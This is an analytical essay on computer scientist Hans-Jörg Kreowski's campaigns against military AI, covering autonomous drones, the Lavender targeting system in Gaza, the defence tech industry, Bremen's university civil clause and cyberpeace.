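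The engineers relied on expert systems, programs that apply many if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. The vehicles were to use about 5,000 rules and run them a hundred times faster than was then possible. By the end of the 1980s the engineers were far from their goals, and the department cut the programme short. Kreowski and Lye still regard the programme as the starting point of military AI. They think the aims have hardly changed since, and that machine learning eventually succeeded because computers gained enough memory and speed.

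They are wrong to call AI largely civilian until the 1980s. The American military had paid for much of the field from the start, including an early neural network in the 1950s and the leading university laboratories in the 1960s. They also understate the initiative's budget, giving almost half a billion dollars, while the standard history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, which they cite, gives about a billion.

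They claim that full autonomy is a "software update". A modern armed drone may already be able to navigate, recognise a vehicle in its camera image, follow it and aim. The program then waits for a person to approve the shot. If somebody deletes that step, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. The claim is right for drones that can already do everything else on board. Older drones send their video to people on the ground, who identify the targets, so these drones would need new capabilities and perhaps new computers. Removing the approval step also would not make the recognition reliable.

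In August 2020, an AI built by Heron Systems, a small American company, beat a human pilot five to nil in a simulated F-16 dogfight. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the contest. Kreowski and Lye credit the win to Google's DeepMind, which didn't take part. They may have made the mistake because Heron used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error that DeepMind had made famous. The simulation gave the program perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real pilot has. But Kreowski and Lye are right that DARPA had such programs flying a real F-16 less than three years later.

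Kreowski and Lye use the dogfight to suggest that Europe's next fighter might fly without a pilot. Germany, France and Spain planned the fighter as part of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which Kreowski and Lye expect to cost more than a hundred billion euros. A fighter would lead a group of armed and unarmed drones, and a data network called the combat cloud would connect them all almost instantly. In a 2018 test, Airbus had one person in a Learjet command five drones, which flew in formation, avoided a simulated threat and made up for the loss of one drone. In a 2019 paper, the German army imagined up to 15,000 autonomous aircraft forming swarms.

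These plans make it hard to believe that a person will decide on every shot, because nobody can supervise thousands of aircraft individually. Kreowski and Lye also mention the military's main argument for swarms, that crews can stay at a safe distance. Dassault and Airbus spent 2025 arguing over who should lead work on the FCAS fighter, and at the end of that year the governments postponed their decision on the next phase. The aircraft was not due in service until about 2040, so in 2026 Europe is still far from having the air force the article describes.

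Command software has advanced further. The 1983 navy project consisted of several expert systems that monitored which ships were ready, compared the two sides' strength, simulated a campaign and drafted plans. Armies now feed such software live data from sensors, vehicles and satellites. The German army wants to connect up to 25,000 vehicles and 155,000 soldiers. The Pentagon and US intelligence services have moved much of their data to commercial clouds, at first mainly Amazon's and later those of all the large providers. The public hardly notices this, but Kreowski and Lye consider it at least as important as drones.

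### What happened in Ukraine

Kreowski published a first assessment of the drone war in Ukraine in 2022, and he and Lye returned to the subject a year later. They observed that drones mattered even in a war between two regular armies. They wrote that air defences can deal with armed drones fairly well because they fly low and slowly, unless many come at once. They also warned that small drones, some of them converted from commercial models, escape any control. They expected drones to add to existing weapons and replace some of them in the medium term at most.

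Their warning about small drones has proved right. By 2025 drones were causing up to 80 per cent of Russian and Ukrainian casualties, according to The Week's *Death from above*. RUSI's *The Dronization of War* puts Ukraine's supply at about 9,000 drones a day. Russia has also attacked in large numbers, as they feared. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor* (2026) counted a record 6,722 Russian drones and missiles in April 2026, about 224 a day.

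Their remark about air defence holds only for large, slow drones. Kunertova (2023), in *The war in Ukraine shows the game-changing effect of drones*, argues that the effect depends on the kind of drone, and that armies had not yet found an effective answer to the small ones. The main defence has been jamming the radio link. Both sides have responded with drones controlled through a trailing glass fibre, and with drones that keep following a target the pilot has chosen even if the link breaks. The "software update" has thus arrived in small steps, each taken for a practical reason.

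Most of these drones still have a human pilot, and this hasn't protected civilians. *Drohnenkrieg in der Ukraine*, the issue of Ukraine-Analysen that contains Kryzhanivska (2025), also documents Russian drone attacks on civilians along the Dnipro. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that such attacks in the Kherson region were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on a screen. Precise weapons protect bystanders only if the people using them want to spare them. This weakens both the common argument that precision makes war more humane and any hope that keeping a human in charge is enough.

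The war in Ukraine challenges Kreowski's answer to the protection argument more than it does his other arguments. Germany could have protected its soldiers by bringing them home from Mali or Afghanistan, but Ukraine cannot withdraw from its own territory. It has used cheap drones to make up for a shortage of shells and soldiers, and European governments now want them for defence against Russia. His 2020 appeal was about camps abroad and doesn't cover a country defending its own territory. A pacifist can still reject the weapons, but then has to explain how else an invaded country should defend itself.

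### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army had used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender compared people's behaviour and communications with those of known militants and marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man had entered his home, and the army then bombed the house, usually at night with his family inside.

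On 29 April 2024, the research and campaign group Informationsstelle Militarisierung, FIfF and a working group against armed drones demanded that states outlaw targeted killing with such systems as a war crime. Berliner Gazette's *The Myth of ‘Targeted Killing’*, an English version of the statement, names four representatives of the organisations, but not Kreowski.

The statement relies on Abraham's account of how the army checked the system. Officers examined a sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000, some 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Among them were police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a fighter, and people using a phone that a fighter had once owned. FIfF compares this with the case of Zabet Amanullah, an Afghan civilian whom American forces killed in 2010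 (the statement gives the year as 2011) because they thought his phone belonged to a Taliban leader. The comparison is fair, but the statement also calls the attacks in Gaza signature strikes, even though the army usually knew the name of the man it was attacking and used patterns to infer that he was a fighter.

Officers seem to have approved targets with little scrutiny. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) recounts that they had sweeping permission to adopt the list without further examination, and that some called themselves a "rubber stamp". This account supports what Kreowski told parliament in 2019 much better than the civilian death toll he used then. The Israeli army disputes the account, denies using AI to identify terrorists, and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

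The demand to outlaw such killing conflates the army's tolerance for civilian deaths with its use of software to find targets. According to Abraham's sources, the army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking fighter and more than 100 for a senior commander. People set those limits, which would have applied even if Lavender had made no errors. Knowingly causing excessive civilian harm is already a war crime, whatever software helped to find the target. The software added scale, because no staff of analysts could have produced so many names so quickly. Verfassungsblog argues that the state remains responsible for violations when it uses such systems. FIfF and its partners would presumably agree, since they insist that soldiers can't hand responsibility to a machine. A new prohibition would help mainly if it set a minimum for human checking, which the statement doesn't attempt.

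### The technology companies

In *Kriegsrasseln mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), whose title plays on the German for sabre-rattling, Kreowski calls Lavender an example of how cruelly armies can use AI in war. He mainly asks whether the excitement about AI is changing the military-industrial complex, the close association of armed forces and arms makers.

In 2019 Kreowski called most plans for military AI wishful thinking, apart from autonomous weapons, but in 2025 he wrote that all three aims of the Strategic Computing Initiative had led to systems that work well. Generative AI, which produces text and images, began as a mostly civilian business, but armed forces hope it will shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it.

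Kreowski believes the push comes from technology companies and their investors, almost all of them American, and names Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI among others. The Pentagon offers these companies large sums of money without competition from Chinese firms, and they can present themselves as defenders of the nation. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, promises to save Western civilisation and expects to earn tens of billions of dollars a year from doing so. Kreowski gives three examples of the result. The Pentagon uses Palantir's Maven Smart System around the world to combine data from many sources into one picture for military planning. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt wants to build fully autonomous drones through his company White Stork. Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon began in early 2025 with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, uses language models to speed up planning by commanders.

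The commercial motive is plausible, but it doesn't show that the products are bad or unnecessary. Schmidt's drone business has supplied Ukraine with interceptors that shoot down Russian attack drones. Kreowski calls the companies inexperienced and rather incompetent in military strategy, yet Palantir has worked for American forces and intelligence services for about two decades. He is also wrong to treat China only as a rival that American firms can ignore at home. The RUSI study found that NATO countries could hardly build as many drones as Ukraine does without Chinese materials and parts.

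Kreowski also suspects that the 2023 warnings that AI might wipe out humanity distract from the real problems. He writes that the signatories don't explain how a machine would come to act on its own initiative or get the means to kill everyone. One of the warnings came from the Future of Life Institute, whose pledge against autonomous weapons he had cited with approval in 2018. The bosses of AI companies may have had their own reasons for signing, but many independent scientists signed as well, and doubts about motives don't show that the warnings are wrong.

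Kreowski's argument about the arms race is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether the technology works. He thinks the prospect of superiority through generative AI makes war more likely, "whether actually given or only supposed". If one side believes it can win quickly, it has less reason to avoid a fight, and the other side has to catch up. He expects China to keep pace with the United States and perhaps overtake it, and Russia to follow. If the systems then don't work as expected, armies will find out during a war. He had made the same argument about Reagan's missile defence, and it has held up better than his doubts about what computers can do.

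The same reasoning makes it risky for one country to stop alone, and the article offers no solution. Kreowski recommends watching developments closely and wishes that people would use AI against poverty, waste and climate change instead. International rules on autonomous weapons might not help much with the systems he describes here, because such rules would probably not cover a program like Lavender, which produces a list for an officer to approve.

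## Keeping research civilian and the internet peaceful

International rules on weapons take effect after somebody has already built the software. Kreowski's other two campaigns start earlier. One is for civil clauses, which commit universities to research for peaceful purposes only. The other is cyberpeace, FIfF's campaign for disarmament on the internet and a ban on cyberattacks by states. Supporters of the civil clause have won a law in his home state of Bremen, but leading politicians there now want to repeal it.

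### The Bremen resolutions

On 14 May 1986, the University of Bremen's highest decision-making body, the Academic Senate, passed its first resolution rejecting any part in research with a military use or aim. It also asked the university's members to refuse topics and funds that could serve armament. Hurwitz and Rundé (2020), in *Arbeitsgruppe*, connect the decision with the Cold War and the arms race in space, which Kreowski attacked in his 1986 lecture. The Allies had earlier imposed a similar rule on the Technische Universität Berlin, but Bremen was the first German university to adopt one voluntarily, according to Böhm (2026), in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*.

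A second resolution, on 26 June 1991, dealt with hiring. According to *Liste aktueller Zivilklauseln sortiert nach dem Datum ihres Bestehens*, a collection of German clauses, new staff were to do no military research in Bremen and preferably not to come from arms research.

The clause came under pressure when OHB, a Bremen satellite maker that also works for the armed forces, paid for a professorship. In February 2011, 63 Bremen academics, many of them retired professors, complained in an open letter that companies were gaining influence over research by funding chairs, and called OHB's chair especially problematic. The left-wing weekly Jungle World reported that the rector, Wilfried Müller, thanked the company and wanted to "update" the clause because the geopolitical situation had changed. The student union, AStA der Universität Bremen (2011), replied that any change would in effect abolish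 the clause, and listed FIfF as an organization among its supporters.

The clause's supporters won on 25 January 2012, when the Academic Senate confirmed it with one vote against and three abstentions. The new text adds the sentence "The University of Bremen is committed to peace and pursues only civilian purposes." Ralf Streibl, a FIfF member who helped to draft it, says the result surprised many (Streibl (2012), in *Bremer Universität bestätigt Zivilklausel*). The new text was also slightly weaker than the 1986 version, which called for researchers to refuse work that could serve armament. The 2012 version calls for public discussion first and rejection only if necessary.

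Four months later a local broadcaster revealed that the university had worked on a defence ministry project called BüLAND from 2003 to 2006, as a subcontractor of OHB. The University of Bremen's *University Rector Wilfried Müller Unequivocal on Civilian Clause* described the project as basic research on data transmission with openly available results, for which the university received about 100,000 euros. The professors had reported everything correctly, but nobody had checked the project against the clause. The rector attributed this to the volume of the university's outside funding, which was 65 million euros.

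The administration then searched its records for the names of known arms companies and for suspicious titles. It found more than ten projects in nine years, according to the Left party's motion *Transparenz über Projekte der Bremischen Rüstungsindustrie an den Hochschulen herstellen* (DIE LINKE in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft, 2012). Such a search finds only the obvious cases. The US defence department had also paid for research at the university, which the student group Arbeitskreis Militär & Universität (2014) discussed in a booklet.

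Because the disputes kept coming back, the state parliament put the clause into law on 19 March 2015. Section 4 of the Bremen university law requires universities to pursue "exclusively peaceful purposes" in research, teaching and study. Section 7b requires each university to adopt a civil clause and set a procedure for complying with it. Universities may also set up a commission.

Kreowski wrote an article about this history for *Wissenschaft und Frieden* in 2015. The article's title calls the clause a *Lehrstück*, a play that teaches a lesson, in seven stages. His clearest public intervention came a year later and concerned the Hochschule Bremen, a university of applied sciences that had adopted its own clause in 2012.

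### Six soldiers in a computer science course

The Hochschule had reserved nine places for the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, in a computer science course for women, and six soldiers had enrolled. A spokesman said in Radio Bremen's *Unterstützt die Hochschule Bremen den "Cyberwar"?* (2016) that the women were training only for administrative work, that the curriculum contained nothing military, and that companies had long used the same offer. Kreowski called the arrangement a "gross breach of the civil clause". He asked who could guarantee that the soldiers would not receive further training later. He said that even in administration they would help send soldiers and equipment into action.

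This argument is too broad, because it would also require the Hochschule to turn away anyone who later wanted to do the army's accounts. A narrower and more convincing objection is that an agreement to reserve places makes the institution a supplier of trained staff to the armed forces, whatever it teaches them. The lawyer Bernd Hoppe argued in a legal opinion, which Hurwitz and Rundé summarise, that the law demands *exclusively* peaceful purposes and that the Bundeswehr doesn't pursue only those. The state's justice department had reached the opposite conclusion in May 2016.

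The Hochschule maintained that the Bundeswehr pursues only peaceful aims. The two sides therefore agreed on the clause's wording but disagreed about whether an army serves peace. No drafting can settle that disagreement, which explains why the clause has led to many disputes but few decisions.

### How a clause works, and where it fails

In July 2011, during the dispute over the clause, the university's legal office called it a moral appeal without sanctions. The rector told the Academic Senate before the vote in January 2012 that professors who ignored it would face no disciplinary action. Streibl accepts this but thinks the clause still has effects. If a professor started military research and team members refused to take part, the university would have to protect them. It could also deny the professor any money beyond the guaranteed basic funding. For years, some departments had raised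 the clause with job candidates and possible partners.

These effects depend on people knowing what a project is for. Hurwitz and Rundé, two computer science students, complained in 2020 that the university had published no procedure for checking projects, and that outsiders could not find out whether it had one, although the law had required it for almost five years. They wanted every application for outside money to state whether the project complied, and a commission to make binding decisions. They also demanded punishment under criminal law.

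Declarations and a commission would fill a gap, but criminal penalties go too far. A criminal offence needs a clear definition, so that people know beforehand what is forbidden. Streibl himself thinks any attempt to define acceptable projects in advance is bound to fail.

The difficulty is dual-use research, which can serve both civilian and military ends. In 2015 the new rector, Bernd Scholz-Reiter, objected that any research can be used both ways, as the university's own magazine reported (Universität Bremen, 2015). That is an exaggeration, but only a small one in computing. A method that routes driverless trucks to parcels can also route them to ammunition. Kreowski had said much the same in his 1986 lecture. A clause that forbids everything that *could* serve armament forbids a good part of his own research.

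Other universities have tried narrower rules. In 1991 the Technische Universität Berlin conceded that it couldn't protect its results from military misuse by others, and chose to assess the purpose of each project instead. In doubtful cases the applicant has to show that the aim is not primarily military. If doubts remain, the university will not administer the money or employ staff paid from it. In Göttingen, researchers have to report a dual-use project only if they can foresee that somebody intends a military use. Dortmund's model contract obliges the client to use the results only for civilian purposes, although a university would struggle to detect a breach.

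Hurwitz and Rundé suggest judging research by who funds it. They write that the US defence department may fund only work with a possible military use, apart from medical research, so anyone who takes its money knows what the funder wants. Checking the funder is easier than predicting how people will use an algorithm in ten years. BüLAND would have failed this test, yet its results were public and later helped the university win civilian grants. If the civilian grants had come first, any army could still have read the same findings. A clause can therefore control whom a university works for much better than how others use the knowledge it produces.

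A clause that bans research for military computing can still allow teaching and research about it. In 2018 Kreowski was an examiner of Thomas Gruber's Bremen dissertation on mathematics, computing and modern warfare. A university that wants to judge its own projects needs people who understand military computing.

### Academic freedom and the defence of the country

Critics of civil clauses appeal first to the German constitution, which guarantees the freedom of research. Hans-Detlef Horn, a professor of public law in Marburg, objects that the clauses legally bind research to the goal of peace and rule out any work that the military will or could use (Horn (2012)). He fears a university with an official political line. Stuby mocks this worry in *Streit um die Zivilklausel* as the spectre haunting Germany.

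Streibl replies that no university resolution can override the constitution, and that Bremen's didn't try to, because it didn't forbid anyone to do military research. This defense works for the 2012 resolution, but only because the resolution can't be enforced. Supporters can't defend the clause as a mere appeal and also demand that the state punish those who ignore it. Horn's objection applies more strongly to the 2015 law, which refers to a duty and uses the word "exclusively". The constitution supports both sides. Its preamble commits the German people to world peace, but the constitution also provides for armed forces, and Scholz-Reiter asked whether a university could really be barred from doing research for them.

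The other main objection is that a democracy has to be able to defend itself. In 2023 the defence ministry said that soldiers serve peace and have a right to the best possible equipment, including the results of university research. *Nein zu Rüstungsforschung* (2023), a statement by supporters of the clause in Cologne, quotes this to reject it. *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran, 2026) describes how, since Russia's attack on Ukraine, politicians have increasingly called for universities to align research and teaching with military goals.

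The ministry's argument is weaker than it looks, because a civil clause doesn't stop companies and institutes outside the universities from doing military research. Christian Rieck of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, complains that clauses put universities at a disadvantage against such institutes (Rieck (2024), in *Zeitenwende?*). But if the work moves elsewhere, the clause doesn't deprive the armed forces of much either. Kreowski wants to end the link between computing and war, and a clause at one university can at most end that university's part in it, though this may be reason enough to adopt one for someone who believes that scientists answer for their own work.

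The two sides also disagree about how much military research there is to stop. Rieck denies that German science has become more military since 1990 and says that military research has lost much of its relative importance. He adds that it can't solve universities' underfunding. The sums that came to light in Bremen were small. BüLAND brought in a sum equal to about 0.15 per cent of the outside funding that the rector mentioned, and the Hochschule's eight projects with arms companies between 2005 and 2012 were worth about 88,000 euros in total. These sums fit Rieck's view that science has not become more military, but nobody had looked very hard for military research.

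Even the number of clauses is disputed, because many are so vague. Krause (2014) counted five among more than 450 institutions and dismissed others as statements about peace too general to be called clauses. The August 2018 version of the collection of clauses has 64 entries. One is the University of Kiel, whose motto since 1665 has been that peace is the highest good. Many of the others date from 2015, when universities in North Rhine-Westphalia adopted clauses after a new state law.

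### Clauses in retreat

Civil clauses in state law have proved easy to remove. Lower Saxony's lasted only from 1993 to 2002. North Rhine-Westphalia dropped its clause in 2019, and in 2024 Bavaria prohibited its universities from having civil clauses. According to an undated working paper by the trade union ver.di, only Bremen and Thuringia still have one in their university laws.

A new draft before the University of Kassel's senate in November 2026 softened the university's civil clause, which had committed research and teaching to exclusively peaceful aims. The draft no longer ruled out military research. According to Hog (2026), in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck*, it encouraged researchers to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to be aware that civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Supporters of civil clauses treat dual use as a reason for public scrutiny, but the draft made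 it a reason to leave the decision to the individual. In *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the staff initiative Zivile Universität Kassel asked instead for an elected ethics commission with binding powers, much as Hurwitz and Rundé had done in Bremen. Students occupied the university in protest.

On 3 December 2026 the Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP announced they would take legal action against Bremen's clause. The state's science minister, the Green politician Henrike Müller, also wants to abolish it, although she tabled the motion to put it into law in 2015, as Böhm reports. If the case reaches a judgment, a court may have to decide the question that Horn raised. The parliament could also repeal the clause before then, which would again leave the university with only a resolution without sanctions.

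### Cyberpeace

Kreowski linked his two campaigns in November 2016, when Bremen scientists and peace activists held a two-day event on cyberwar and asked how far the city's universities contributed to it. He told Radio Bremen that a campaign to disarm the internet and outlaw cyberattacks under international law had been running for about two years. Ursula von der Leyen, then defence minister, was setting up a cyber command with about 13,500 posts, almost as many as the navy had. Most of the staff would look after the Bundeswehr's own computers, but a small unit was to sabotage enemy military systems if necessary.

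FIfF demands more than a ban. It wants states to adopt purely defensive strategies, spare the power and water supplies that civilians depend on, and disclose software flaws they find. It also asks them not to answer a cyberattack with conventional weapons. Kreowski wrote about the subject with Stefan Hügel and Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht in a 2018 handbook chapter, "Cyberwar and Cyberpeace". Later public events included cyberpeace forums and a hearing on war with AI on 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

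The demand about software flaws is the most technical of these. An attacker usually needs a flaw in a computer's software to break into it. An intelligence agency that discovers one can tell the manufacturer, who then repairs it for everyone, or keep it secret and write a program that exploits it. The secret is useful only while the flaw remains unrepaired, which leaves everyone who uses the software vulnerable, including hospitals and waterworks in the agency's own country. Kreowski therefore regards secretly kept flaws, and not only the attacks themselves, as a danger to civilians.

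The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is the standard example. The US National Security Agency had kept a flaw in Windows secret and built a tool to exploit it. Hackers obtained and published the tool, and somebody used it to spread a program that locked computers around the world. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so the victims' slow updates were also to blame. But they would have had much longer to install the fix if the agency had reported the flaw as soon as it was found.

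WannaCry also illustrates the usual objection to a ban, that it is hard to prove who carried out an attack. The US government did not publicly blame North Korea until December 2017. Attackers can work through computers in other countries and plant false clues. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea, but Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence. Compliance is just as hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but an attack program fits on a memory stick, and security companies use similar tools to test their clients' networks.

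FIfF's demand that states not retaliate with conventional weapons makes the first problem somewhat less serious. A government that can't be sure who attacked it might bomb the wrong country, so doubt about the culprit is a reason for restraint. But this doesn't help enforce a ban. The history of biological weapons, which Kreowski compares to autonomous weapons, shows what a ban without inspections can achieve. The 1972 convention made biological weapons disreputable, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge programme.

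A government can start disclosing security flaws immediately, without having to trust its enemies. Its own hospitals become safer even if no other state follows, but its intelligence services lose a way into other people's computers.
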